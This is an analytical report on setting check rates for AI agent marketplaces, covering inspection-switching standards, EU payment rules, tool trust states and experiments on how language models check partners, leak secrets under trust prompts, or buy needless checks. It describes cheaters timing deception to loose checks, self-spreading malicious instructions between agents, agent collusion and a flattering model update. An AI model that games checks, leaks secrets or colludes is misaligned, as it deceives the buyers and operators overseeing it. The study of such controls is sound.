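An alarm is false if the violation rate is below break-even, because full checking then costs more than it saves. A day above break-even without an alarm counts as a missed alarm. When the rate rises to 5.6%, the operator misses it 19% of the time but usually catches it the next day, after losing about $111,000. A rise to 1% takes ten days to trigger an alarm and loses about $78,000, roughly 70% as much, because it goes undetected for longer.

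A false alarm costs about $23,000 if it leads to five days of full checking, and at a violation rate of 0.3% the operator can expect four a year. It could avoid nearly all of them by switching only after a second alarm within five days. But if the violation rate jumped to 5.6%, the switch would then take 2.5 days instead of 1.2, which adds $111,000 of loss. Waiting is worthwhile only if jumps of that size happen less than about once every 15 months.

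### Normal, tightened and reduced inspection

Factories have used switching rules for decades. Under ISO 2859-1, an international standard that grew out of a US military one, a buyer tests a sample from each lot of goods and accepts the lot if the sample contains few enough defects. Tightened inspection allows fewer defects, and reduced inspection uses a smaller sample. The chart in SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* shows when the buyer switches:

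- from normal to tightened, when two lots out of five or fewer in a row fail
- from tightened back to normal, when five lots in a row pass
- from tightened to no sampling inspection at all, when five lots fail
- from normal to reduced, when a score that builds up over good lots reaches 30
- from reduced back to normal, when one lot fails.

In ISO (1999), tightened inspection protects the consumer when quality deteriorates, while reduced inspection is an incentive that the responsible authority can choose to offer. The rules are meant mainly for a continuing series of lots, so they suit a steady stream of similar jobs better than one-off purchases.

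The rules can be applied to the marketplace by treating each day's 60 checks as a lot that fails at two findings under normal inspection and at one under tightened inspection. After a switch to tightened inspection, a market with a violation rate of 0.1% almost always returns to normal. At 5.6% it almost always reaches the stop, after about five days. A market exactly at the break-even rate reaches the stop 28% of the time. Closing it would be harsh, because at that rate checking every job costs no more than checking none. For the marketplace, the last step should therefore be to check every job instead of closing.

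A revised edition of ISO 2859-1 adds a step for looser checking, skip-lot sampling, in which a buyer leaves some lots uninspected. Vandenbemden (2026), in *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1*, reported that the final draft was approved in December 2025, but that editors had introduced errors that needed fixing before publication. Skip-lot sampling already has its own standard, ISO 2859-3, whose contents list on standards.ie includes procedures for choosing lots at random and for disqualification.

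### Payment firms that may skip a check

In the EU, a customer who pays online normally has to prove their identity in two independent ways, such as with a password and a phone. This is called strong customer authentication. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) lets a payment firm skip it for low-risk payments. The firm must analyse each payment in real time and find no warning signs, such as malware or an unusual location. The payment must also be under a ceiling, which the regulation sets in a table based on the firm's fraud rate.

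| Payments up to | Highest fraud rate, cards | Highest fraud rate, credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

A firm with a card fraud rate of 0.08% may therefore skip authentication up to €100 but not for a €200 payment.

The break-even rule, c / (d L), also gives lower permitted rates for larger losses. If the loss equals the payment, the expected fraud loss on a card payment at the three ceilings is 13, 15 and 5 cents. The first two are roughly equal, as they would be if the cost of checking were fixed. The third ceiling is about three times as strict, perhaps because the Commission wanted to be cautious with large payments.

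The regulation's article on the *Calculation of fraud rates* defines the rate as the value of fraudulent remote payments divided by the value of all remote payments of that type over 90 days. Fraud counts even if the firm recovers the money, and auditors review the figures. Because the total includes authenticated payments, the overall rate can be low even when fraud is high among unauthenticated ones. If 80% of the value is authenticated and has 0.02% fraud, and the other 20% is not and has 0.4% fraud, the overall rate is 0.096%. The firm keeps its €100 exemption although fraud on the unauthenticated payments is three times the limit.

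A firm whose rate exceeds the limit must immediately tell its regulator and describe how it will fix the problem. Under the article on *Cessation of exemptions based on transaction risk analysis*, it loses the exemption for that band after two consecutive quarters over the limit. It can regain the exemption after one quarter at or below the limit, once it has notified the regulator and provided evidence. The European Banking Authority (EBA) explained that firms already needed a compliant rate to use the exemption on the day the rules took effect in September 2019.

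Under this rule, tightening takes more quarters than relaxing, whereas under the factory standard relaxing takes longer. A firm whose card fraud rate alternated quarterly between 0.20% and 0.12% would keep its €100 exemption indefinitely, even though its average rate would be above the limit. It would still have to report every breach.

Payment firms can tolerate a slower rule than the marketplace can. Cardholders usually notice fraud on their statements, so a firm still learns its fraud rate when it skips authentication. It may also resume authenticating any payment at any time. A marketplace that waited two quarters at a violation rate of 5.6% would lose about $16 million.

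The European Parliament has provisionally scheduled its vote on the EU's new Payment Services Regulation for 14 December 2026, and most of the rules would apply from late 2028 or 2029, according to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026). Payment firms would have to refund unauthorised payments by the end of the next business day unless they have grounds to suspect fraud or gross negligence by the customer. DLA Piper (2026) writes that firms will also have to adapt authentication to users' behaviour and to new kinds of fraud. The bands may change too, since Sartor and Orban (2026), in *Payment Services Regulation (PSR) in 2026*, expect the EBA to produce new standards on authentication, monitoring and exemptions within a year of the regulation entering into force.

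### Six trust states for shared tools

Both of these regimes predate AI agents. In *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks*, Sharma, Uttam and Kumar (2026), three Ericsson engineers, propose one for agents that manage phone networks. An agent from one vendor may rely on a tool from another, such as one that recommends antenna settings. If the tool's vendor notices a fault and restricts the tool internally, nobody tells the other vendor's agent, which keeps using it. The engineers want every tool to have a trust state that all vendors can see.

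The state depends on a score that starts at 100. Points come off when the tool's recommendations drift from approved settings, contradict each other or worsen the network's performance, and when it touches equipment outside its remit. These are the default settings:

| State | What the tool may do | Moves down when | Moves up when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | act under closer watch | it commits a critical violation or has too many anomalies | it has spent at least 7 days with few anomalies |
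| Trusted | everything | score falls below 70 | – |
| Monitored | everything, under closer watch | score is below 50, after at least 24 hours | 14 days without anomalies and a score of at least 80 |
| Restricted | read only | score is below 20, after at least 4 hours | operator approves and score is at least 70 |
| Revoked | nothing | operator removes it for good | operator approves and the cause is fixed |
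| Deregistered | nothing, permanently | – | – |

A tool can fall from Trusted to Revoked in 28 hours, but returning to Trusted takes at least 14 days and two approvals. The gap between scores of 70 and 80 keeps a tool near the limit from switching states every few hours.

The downward steps look too gentle. If a tool's score drops from 80 to 20 at once, the tool becomes Monitored and can still change the network for another 24 hours. At the two calls a minute that Sharma and colleagues assume, it could make 2,880 calls in that time, unless the agents that use it stop by themselves or the operator changes the thresholds, which overrides the waiting times. Under the default weights, no single type of penalty can take off more than 30 points, so a tool with a perfect score could access equipment outside its remit once and remain Trusted. Only a tool that is still Learning can go straight to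 Revoked. It would be safer if a severe violation could move a tool straight to Revoked from any state.

Sharma and colleagues simulated 15 agents and 30 tools from three vendors. With no trust system, a fault affected 7.71 services on average before anyone contained it. This fell to 3.82 when each vendor tracked only its own tools, to 3.24 when vendors also sent each other direct alerts, and to 3.01 under the proposal. Most of the benefit therefore came from having any alerts at all. The result also follows largely from the assumptions, since the simulation assumed an average detection time of 55 milliseconds under the proposal and three hours with no trust system. According to the paper, the figures count the calls made before detection, but this is hard to reconcile with the assumptions, because two calls a minute for three hours would be 360. The paper leaves comparing the six states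 with a simpler scheme to future work.

The proposal also penalises tools that depend on a faulty one, halving the penalty at each step along the chain. In a test with planted faults, this caught 91.7% of the affected tools, but 31.7% of the tools it restricted were fine. Sharma and colleagues defend the false alarms by arguing that a missed fault in a live network is far worse than a brief restriction. One fault set off several penalties in 23.4% of cases, and counting only the largest penalty cut wrongful revocations from 4.1% to 1.8% of tools. A marketplace would need a similar rule, because one bad model update can make hundreds of workers fail on the same day.

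Who decides is still an open question. Each vendor scores its own tools, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that vendors have a reason to understate their own faults and exaggerate those of rivals. The only defence in their proposal is logs that someone could audit later.

### Why relaxing should take more evidence

In the marketplace, a day of light checking at a violation rate of 5.6% costs about $89,500 more than full checking would. A day of full checking at 0.3% wastes about $4,600. If these are the only two possible rates, the operator should switch to light checking only when it is at least 95% sure that the rate is back to 0.3%.

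It also takes more checks to show that a violation rate is low than to suspect that it is high. Two violations in 60 checks are enough to raise suspicion, but it takes 600 clean checks to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below break-even. This matters for regimes that still sample when they are strict, as the factory standard does.

Full checking removes that problem because 10,000 checks measure the rate accurately within a day, but only the rate under full checking. If a faulty update caused the alarm and its owner has fixed it, the operator could safely loosen checking the next day. If cheats caused the alarm, they may be waiting for checking to loosen, and a month of clean results under full checking would look the same as a real improvement.

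The operator can learn more by relaxing in stages. Suppose it first drops to checking 18.5% of jobs, the rate that makes faking unprofitable when the penalty is $100. It then runs 1,850 checks a day and finds about five violations if the violation rate is 0.3%, or about 17 if that rate has gone back up to 1%, so one day is enough to tell the two apart. At 60 checks a day, running as many checks would take about a month.

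### Why some random checks must remain

The alarm has to use the random checks, because checks aimed at suspicious jobs give a biased estimate of the overall violation rate.

More daily checks trigger the alarm sooner, but they also cost money and cause more false alarms. Suppose the violation rate is usually 0.3% and jumps to 5.6% about once a year, and each false alarm leads to five days of full checking. If two findings trigger the alarm, the cheapest number is about 45 checks a day. If the rate jumps four times a year instead, the cheapest number is about 65.

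Sixty checks are enough to notice a change, but not to deter faking. They cover 0.6% of jobs, so a worker that gains $20 from faking a job would be deterred only by a penalty of about $3,700 or more. An operator that relies on deterrence has to keep the higher checking rate, even after months with no violations found.

### Cheats who know the rules

Suppose a gang of workers handles 500 of the 10,000 daily jobs and knows that each alarm leads to exactly five days of full checking. It fakes every job while checks are light and works honestly while they are strict. An alarm comes after 1.3 days on average, so the gang delivers about 660 bad jobs in each 6.3-day cycle. Buyers lose about $21,000 a day, and the checks cost another $7,900 a day. The total is nearly three times the $10,000 a day that permanent full checking would cost, and the gang would never cheat under permanent full checking.

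As a remedy, Sharma and colleagues double the learning period each time a tool returns from revocation, up to eight times the original length. If the marketplace extended its strict period in the same way, from five days to 40, the gang's damage would fall to about $3,200 a day, but the operator would still pay for full checking nearly all the time. Expelling the gang's members when checks catch them would be cheaper, provided they can't return under new names.

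The operator could also choose the length of the strict period at random and keep it secret, just as a buyer testing a partner should hide when the tests will stop. But deterrence works only if workers know that checks are likely, so the operator should publish and commit to a minimum check rate while keeping the alarm threshold and the date of the next relaxation secret.

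## How do current AI agents decide when to check a partner?

The schemes described so far assume that an operator chooses the check rate. A buyer can also let its agent decide whether to check a partner's work before relying on it. A few recent experiments measure what language models do when given this choice.

### Checking a teammate for one coin

In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) built a game in which four agents must escape from a room by entering a four-part password. Each agent solves the puzzle for one part and publishes an answer that the others can use but not see. In each round, an agent can pass, pay one coin to see a teammate's puzzle and solve it independently, or volunteer a password. A correct password frees everyone still alive, and a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, the game kills one agent at random. Agents start each game with four coins, and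 those that escape keep what they haven't spent.

The model under test plays A, B and C. Chen scripted D to give right or wrong answers on a fixed schedule, usually over 11 games. D's teammates aren't told when D is wrong, so they have to infer it from a volunteer's death or from two conflicting answers to D's puzzle.

Some models check often regardless of partner, so Chen compared each model with a copy of itself that had no memory of earlier games, and used the drop in checks below that baseline as a measure of trust. The experiment covered six models, with at least 50 memoryless games for each. The samples with memory were small, with five runs per model with a reliable D and ten for each schedule of failures.

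| Model | Checks per game, no memory | Checks per game, D always right | Checks per game, D wrong in game 1 only | Share of checks aimed at D, no memory | Share aimed at D, D wrong in game 1 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 24% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 24% | 25% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 7% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 3% | 28% |
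| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 14% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 26% | 22% |

When partner D was reliable, the four larger models checked it about 60% to 85% less often than copies of themselves without memory. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept checking nearly six times a game, although D was never wrong. GPT-5.4-mini, which already checked little, cut back slightly. Chen's results table lists that drop as statistically reliable, but according to the appendix it could be due to chance.

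After teammate D failed once early on, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed far more of their checks at D. The two Claude models, Opus and Sonnet, aimed no larger a share of their checks at D than they did without memory, so Chen describes them as re-checking the whole team. But when D failed in both of the first two games, Opus and Sonnet also aimed more than half of their checks at D.

The timing of failures also affected which partners the models checked, though it hardly changed the total number of checks. When D failed in games 1 and 2, Sonnet aimed 57% of its later checks at D. When D failed in games 1 and 5, the share was 24%, the same as when D never failed. For Opus, the shares were 53% and 37%.

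### How this compares with the rules

Chen's game has a break-even rate too. Suppose an agent is sure of every answer except D's. If it volunteers without checking, it keeps four coins when D is right and none when D is wrong. If it checks D first, it keeps three coins either way. Checking therefore earns more coins on average only if D is wrong more than 25% of the time.

A check also uses up the agent's turn. If nobody else volunteers in that round, the agent has a one-in-four chance of dying. This lowers the value of checking first to 2.25 coins and raises the break-even rate to 44%.

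D failed in at most three of the 11 games, or 27%. In the schedules with one or two failures, never checking D would have earned more on average than always checking it. The game's payoffs therefore favour agents that check less, and GPT-5.1, which checked least, had the highest score on every schedule.

Gemini 2.5 Flash scored lowest on every schedule, with about one coin per agent per game. Its agents volunteered half as often as GPT-5.1's, and 99% of their deaths came in rounds when nobody volunteered. Chen concludes that requiring agents to check as much as possible is not a safety policy. That is right where delay does serious harm, and this game is designed so that delay kills agents. In most markets, though, waiting a minute for a check adds a few cents to its cost.

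Simple counting, of the kind used in Bayesian updating, predicts some of the other results. An agent that knows nothing about D might start with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which puts D's failure rate at 50%. Two games in which D answers correctly lower the estimate to 25%. If D fails in the first game, it then takes five correct games to reach 25%. Chen found that models cut their checks slowly after an early failure. Counting alone would produce this pattern, though Chen likens it to people's habit of giving bad impressions more weight than good ones.

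The models were warier after a failure in game 2 than after one in game 5. Counting failures does not explain this, because a count gives each failure the same weight whenever it happens. A rule that lets old evidence fade predicts the opposite, with more wariness after the later failure. Chen suggests that the models carry the record forward as a short story, in which two failures in a row mean "D is unreliable" and two scattered ones do not.

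The bigger difference between the game and a market is that D's errors are scripted, so D does not exploit lapses in checking. A model that stops checking suffers only the damage from errors already scheduled. When D was reliable, GPT-5.1 checked it in roughly one game in 17 and Gemini 3.1 Pro never did, both far below the 18.5% rate that deters cheating in the marketplace.

A partner that wanted to cheat could also have predicted the checks, so they were not the kind of spot checks that deterrence requires. In the opening round of the memoryless games, every model looked only at the first two puzzles. The models reached D's puzzle, the fourth, later if at all.

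### Paying for checks that can't change the decision

Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, tested seven models, most of them newer than Chen's six, on 324 scenarios of working with unreliable partners. Each scenario gives all the probabilities and costs, so Chu and Huang could calculate the cheapest choice at every step. GPT-5.6 Sol made that choice at all three steps in 96.9% of the scenarios. The other models did so in 57% to 82%.

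In 74 of the scenarios, the model can pay to test one of two partners before the work begins, and can later replace one of them. Testing is worth its price in 42 of these.

| Model | Needless tests bought (of 32) | Worthwhile tests skipped (of 42) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21 | 8 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 14 | 5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 13 | 4 |
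| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Of the 108 needless tests, 61 could not have reduced later costs. The other 47 could have, but the expected savings were smaller than the cost of the test. In one scenario, every model except Sol ran a test that cost 0.30 and reduced the expected loss by only 0.046.

Better information did not reliably fix the models' mistakes. In 24 of the scenarios, Chu and Huang gave the models the exact probability that each partner was in a good or bad state. GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its earlier mistakes but made three new ones, and Haiku corrected six but made five new ones. An operator that gives an agent a partner's violation rate therefore can't assume the agent will make the right choice.

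Chu and Huang ran each scenario only once per model. Unlike a real market, their scenarios also give the buyer's agent the true probabilities, which makes the decision easier. Sol's result shows that a model can apply the rules almost perfectly when it has all the numbers.

### Trust as a setting in the prompt

An operator could also pass on a partner's good record by writing in the agent's prompt that the partner is trustworthy. *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested how such a setting affects an agent's caution, measured by what the agent gives away rather than how often it checks.

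In Xu and colleagues' experiment, one agent guards a secret, such as the password to a gold warehouse, and another agent asks for help that involves it. The 19 scenarios are set in companies, on a deep-sea expedition and in a Mars colony. The researchers ran 1,488 conversations at three trust levels, labelled 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The published prompts describe trust in words instead of these numbers. For example, the guard is told that it trusts an employee called Jay "very much", or that it does not trust him at all.

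The over-exposure rate is the share of conversations in which the guard's final answer contains more than the task needs. Authorization drift is the variance of that rate across the three trust levels, so it is zero if the trust setting doesn't change the rate.

| Model | Over-exposure, low trust | Over-exposure, medium trust | Over-exposure, high trust | Authorization drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
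| GPT | 5% | 34% | 41% | 0.024 |
| DeepSeek | 12% | 42% | 50% | 0.027 |
| Qwen | 13% | 37% | 56% | 0.031 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5% | 22% | 71% | 0.078 |

These figures come from agents connected through a software framework called AgentScope. The framework mattered about as much as the model. At low trust, DeepSeek over-exposed in 12% of conversations on AgentScope and 38% on AutoGen, another framework.

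Some of the disclosures were reasonable. In one scenario the warehouse is on fire, and the manager can't move the gold without help from someone who knows the password. The strict form of the measure counts any release of a secret as over-exposure, even sharing the password with a trusted employee. Each combination of scenario, trust level, model and framework also had only about four conversations on average.

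The "paradox" is that trust supposedly makes agents more successful but less safe, but the paper gives no separate evidence of success. The success rates it quotes for Llama-3-8B (5%, 22% and 71%) are the same as that model's over-exposure rates, and the chart it cites for them plots over-exposure.

Xu and colleagues tried two defences. Splitting each secret between several guards cut Llama's over-exposure at high trust from 71% to 38%, but raised it at low trust from 5% to 15%. They think the low-trust rate rose because the extra messages between guards count as slight exposure. Adding a supervising agent with anti-fraud instructions gave 36% at high trust and 9% at low trust.

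The experiment still shows that a few words about a partner can greatly change an agent's behaviour. If an operator adds "this partner is reliable" to a prompt to save on checks, the agent may also start handing out passwords. The operator can avoid this by keeping the partner's record in the program that schedules checks instead of the prompt.

### Permissions that depend on several signals

*Trust-Gated Capability Control* (Nipu, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) proposes taking this decision away from the language model. A controller decides what each agent may do by scoring it on five signals: the accuracy of its claims, its cooperation, its adherence to its role, its social accountability, and its compliance with the institution's rules.

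After every interaction, the agent passes or fails a check on each signal. Old results fade and a failure counts three times as much as a pass, so the score for a signal with pass rate r settles at

r / (r + 3 (1 − r))

A pass rate of 90% gives a score of 0.75, and a pass rate of 30% gives 0.13. A low score on one signal also lowers the scores of the signals that depend on it. For example, an agent whose claims are often wrong gets a lower score for cooperativeness.

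The controller combines the five scores in an average that stays close to the lowest one. If four scores are 0.75 and one is 0.13, a plain average is 0.63 and the controller's average is about 0.17. An agent keeps a permission only while the combined score and the scores most relevant to that permission are above set thresholds. Nipu and colleagues prove that an agent can't keep risky permissions just by being agreeable once its accuracy score has collapsed.

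Their evaluation is a numerical simulation of one agent, without a language model. After 80 interactions, the agent's pass rate for accuracy falls from about 90% to 30%, though it still behaves cooperatively. Over 400 runs, the controller withdrew the permission after 3.1 interactions on average. This confirms the algebra, but the simulation assumes that the checks can detect when an agent's claims have become unreliable, which is the hard part for a real operator.

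The fast withdrawal may also mean that an honest agent could lose its permission after a couple of chance failures. Under the paper's update rule, two failed checks would lower an accuracy score of 0.75 to only about 0.68, so the combined score was probably just above the threshold before the agent turned bad. Nipu and colleagues do not report how often honest agents would lose permission this way.

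The threshold of 0.55 is also far too loose for the marketplace. A signal settles at that score when about one check in five fails, far above the break-even rate of 0.56%. If each of the five checks cost $1, running all five on all 10,000 jobs would cost $50,000 a day to prevent a $20,000 loss.

### Who should set the check rate?

The operator should set a minimum rate of random checks outside the model, partly because different agents check at very different rates in the same situation. With the same reliable teammate, Gemini 2.5 Flash made about 14 times as many checks as GPT-5.1. If the operator leaves the rate to the agent, switching models can change it unnoticed.

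Language models are also poor at choosing at random. *Failure to Mix* (2025) tested them on matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. It found that when the payoffs were unequal, the models could work out the right odds but did not choose according to them. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) used a similar game and found that several models responded to their own payoffs, although a player's equilibrium odds depend on the opponent's payoffs.

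If the price of a check doubled, an agent with this habit would check less, although the rate that deters cheating would stay the same. Using a random-number generator to decide when to check avoids both problems, and a program that follows the generator can also hold the operator to the announced rate.

*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) likewise argues for building verification into the protocol agents use to deal with one another. In its negotiation experiments, the main measured benefit was more consistent results, with a smaller effect on average efficiency.

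The agent's judgement is still useful for adding checks, since it may notice that a file looks odd or know that the buyer is about to trade on a quote. In the marketplace, a program could pick 18.5% of jobs at random and let the agent request further checks up to, say, $500 a day. The cap is there because several of the newer models buy checks they don't need. Only the random checks should count towards the estimated violation rate.

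For large or unusual jobs, the agent could instead estimate the possible loss and the chance of a violation, and let the program compare them with the cost of a check. This avoids the step where Chu and Huang's models went wrong even with exact probabilities. None of these studies tested this arrangement, and the agent's estimates may be poor, so the operator should compare them with the results of the random checks before relying on them.

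## What if violations are rare, very costly or happen together?

If one job in a hundred goes wrong and each bad job costs $200, the marketplace loses $2 a job on average. It also loses $2 a job on average if one job in a million goes wrong and each bad job costs $2 million. The break-even rule treats the two cases alike, because a $1 check that catches 90% of violations prevents $1.80 of expected loss per job in both. The operator's risk is very different, though, because a single violation costs $200 in the first case and $2 million in the second.

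With 10,000 of the $200 jobs a day and no checks, the operator loses between $16,000 and $24,000 on about 19 days out of 20. With 10,000 of the $2 million jobs a day, it usually loses nothing, but about once every 100 days it loses $2 million. If it has $1 million in reserve, it has a 26% chance of going bankrupt in the first month.

Insurers measure this difference with conditional value at risk, which is the average loss over the worst days, such as the worst 5%. Both kinds of job lose an average of $20,000 a day, but over the worst 5% of days the average is about $24,000 for the $200 jobs and $400,000 for the $2 million jobs.

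Checking every job brings the undetected loss on the $200 jobs down to a steady $2,000 a day. On the $2 million jobs, the operator still has a 31% chance of at least one undetected violation within a year. A second, independent check on every job would cut that chance to 3.6%, but would cost $3.65 million a year and prevent an average of only about $660,000 in losses.

It is also hard to confirm that a violation rate is as low as one in a million. By the bound for clean records, this takes more than three million clean checks, or 11 months of checking every job. An update to the workers' model could then make the result obsolete. It usually makes more sense to limit the loss a single violation can cause.

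### When many agents fail on the same day

The figures for the $200 jobs assume that workers fail independently. If they do, a day with more than 150 bad jobs almost never happens. Suppose instead that most workers run the same model. On a normal day 0.5% of jobs are bad, but on one day in 100 a faulty update spoils half the jobs. The violation rate still averages about 1% and the loss about $20,000 a day, but the worst days cost $1 million.

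A larger market doesn't spread this risk. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, show that as the number of jobs grows, the variance of the average loss per job does not shrink to zero but settles at

s (1 − s) (A − B)²

Here, s is the chance of a shared failure, A is the average loss per job when one happens, and B is the average loss per job when none does. In the example, s is 1%, A is $100 and B is $1, so the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) never falls below $9.85 a job, however many jobs there are. If failures were independent, it would be 20 cents a job at 10,000 jobs and 2 cents at a million.

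There are good reasons to expect shared failures. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, report that three model providers account for more than 80% of deployments. A change at any of them can reach thousands of businesses at once, as happened in 2025 when an OpenAI update made its GPT-4o model more flattering. OpenAI withdrew the update a week later. Researchers have also demonstrated malicious instructions that copy themselves from agent to agent. However, Trout and colleagues add that many developers keep a backup model from another provider, that providers fix flaws quickly, and that no attack on a weakness common to all agents has yet caused a major loss. They also list collusion, in which agents cooperate against the interests of users or society, as one way that groups of agents fail, but write that such failures have not yet caused catastrophic losses.

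Random checks detect shared failures quickly. If half of the jobs are bad, each check has a 45% chance of finding a violation. Suppose the operator spreads 60 checks evenly over the day and stops accepting work after finding a second violation. It will stop after about 740 jobs on average and lose about $74,000 instead of $1 million. To do this, the operator has to review results as they come in.

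A check fails if it has the same fault as the work. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared hundreds of models on two sets of test results. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one set and 60% on the other, about double the baseline predictions or more. The more accurate the models were, the more their errors coincided. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% right, while the best single model got 90.5%.

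These figures suggest that two AI judges are rarely independent, although the figures measure how often wrong answers match, not how often one model misses an error that another has missed. If the second check on a $2 million job misses 60% of the violations that got past the first, instead of 10%, the chance of an undetected violation within a year rises from 3.6% to 20%. A different type of second check, such as running the code or asking a person, is more useful than another model's opinion.

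### Limiting the damage instead of checking more

Several measures can replace some checks or limit the loss when checks fail.

| Measure | What it changes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure cap | L and the tail (the worst losses) | smaller steps, more checks, less choice of model |
| Escrow and delayed settlement | L, while the money can still come back | interest and waiting |
| Deposit | S, and part of L if a check catches the violation | interest on locked money |
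| Insurance | the tail, for whoever holds the policy | a premium above the average loss |
| Cryptographic proof | d, for the property it proves | computing, and a precise specification |
| Refusal | removes the exposure | the value of the job |

Caps are often the cheapest option. A buyer could let an agent move $2 million in steps of $20,000, with a $1 check after each step, for a total of $100 in checks. If the agent has gone wrong, the checks will stop it after it has moved about $22,000 on average. Without the checks, the cap achieves little, since a hijacked agent can move the full $2 million in 100 steps.

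An operator can also cap its reliance on any one model. In the example of the faulty update, if no model handled more than a third of the jobs, the worst day would cost about $340,000 instead of $1 million. Such days would be about three times as common, so the average loss would stay about the same. The drawback is that some jobs would go to a model the buyer would not have chosen.

Delaying settlement makes a violation reversible for a while. At an interest rate of 5% a year, holding a $2 million transfer for a day costs $274, which may be a small price for giving a person time to review it. The delay doesn't help if the agent has leaked a password, because no one can take that back.

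Deposits suit small jobs better than large ones. A deposit that covered the full $2 million would cost $274 a day in interest, 137 times the average loss on the job. Insurance can be much cheaper because one reserve backs many jobs, as long as the jobs don't all fail together.

Some banks have chosen to refuse agents. According to Mint's *AI bots are using credit cards. Banks are racing to keep up*, JPMorgan Chase has been blocking AI agents that try to shop with its customers' cards, while Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup let customers use them. Executives at other large banks told the newspaper that spotting the bots is nearly impossible. If they are right, a bank that refuses agents also depends on a check with a low probability of catching them.

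### Escrow and insurance for agent jobs

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a payment standard that combines several of these measures. The standard separates the worker's fee from any money the worker needs to handle.

For jobs such as writing a report, the buyer puts the fee in escrow. After the worker delivers, an evaluator compares the result with the signed agreement. If the result passes, the worker receives the fee. Otherwise, the buyer gets it back. Escrow protects only the fee, so a buyer in the marketplace who had lost $200 would get back $30.

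If the worker needs the buyer's money to do the job, as when exchanging currency, an insurer (the "underwriter") quotes a premium and may ask the worker for a deposit. In the paper's example, the buyer wants to exchange $10, the premium is 20 cents and the deposit is $1. If both sides accept, the system releases the money, and the insurer repays the buyer if the job fails in a way the policy covers. If either side declines, the job goes ahead only if a person signs to accept the risk.

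Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 such jobs. Amounts varied widely and averaged about $112, and the average failure rate was 15%. Buyers bought cover if they estimated that the average loss was higher than the premium. The larger the deposit, the more often workers refused to put it down.

| Mark-up on the average insured loss | Buyers choosing cover | Reduction in buyers' losses | Insurer's final balance |
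|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 44.6% | 61% | −$1,412 |
| 100% | 12.6% | 24% | positive |

A 60% mark-up left the insurer with the highest balance of those tested, $9,431. Deposits also prevented between 12% and 23% of failures, because riskier workers faced larger deposits and turned the job down more often.

Hua and colleagues conclude from the −$1,412 that insurers need a mark-up because the worst losses exceed a premium equal to the average loss. Their formulas suggest that the negative result was simply bad luck, because an insurer with no mark-up and perfect risk estimates makes exactly zero profit on average and can end any given run above or below zero. The insurer still needs a mark-up, or capital, to survive the unlucky runs.

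The insurer's risk estimates matter more. When it wrongly judged every job safe, it charged nothing, 82% of buyers took the cover, and it finished $67,483 in debt. High demand for cover can therefore mean the insurer is close to bankruptcy.

Two assumptions make the results look better than they would in a real market. The first is that jobs fail independently. When Hua and colleagues varied the deposit rule instead of the mark-up, the insurer's balance reached $11,166. Even that would repay only about 100 average jobs without deposits, so a single faulty update could use it up by making many jobs fail at once. The second is that everyone learns the true outcome of each job. In a real market, the insurer pays only if someone discovers the violation, so the buyer bears any loss that checks miss unless it comes to light later. Violations can be hard to notice because, as Trout and colleagues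 note, failing agents often keep producing plausible but wrong results instead of crashing.

Insurance can also be a poor substitute for checking. With a 60% mark-up, insuring an unchecked $200 job would cost $3.20, while checking it costs $1 and leaves an average undetected loss of 20 cents. On the $2 million jobs, insuring the loss that remains after one check would cost 32 cents a job, much less than a second $1 check. But an insurer would have to accept the one-in-a-million violation rate to offer that price. After 600 clean checks it could be confident only that the rate was below 0.56%, and at that rate the average loss on an unchecked job would be about $11,000.

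A fully insured buyer has no reason to check, because the insurer bears the loss. At a violation rate of 1%, a $1 check is worthwhile to a buyer who bears at least $111 of each $200 loss. An insurer that wants buyers to keep checking has to leave them at least that much of the loss or make checks a condition of the policy.

Xu and colleagues point out in their insurance paper that a premium moves a loss to someone else, while a review or a block can prevent it. They tested a rule on 1,000 records of real coding agents. The rule called for intervention when the expected loss avoided exceeded the cost of intervening. They estimate that this cut conditional value at risk by 72%. Because no insurer has published a claims history for agents, they assigned losses using fixed rules, based on the type of action and the customer's assets, instead of using real claims. Their risk score was also weak,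 ranking a risky run above a safe one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Insurers currently limit their exposure to shared failures by capping policies in the tens of millions of dollars and excluding events such as a large outage at a model provider. A buyer's policy may therefore not cover a failure that affects many companies' agents at once. Trout and colleagues, several of whom work for insurers, expect that private insurers could eventually absorb catastrophes in the low tens of billions of dollars, and that governments would have to cover anything larger.

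### Proving everything or sampling and insuring

Hu and Rong (2025), in *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, compare six reasons one agent might have to rely on another.

| Basis for trust | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | the agent's description of itself | nobody has verified it |
| Brief | a credential from a third party | it may be out of date |
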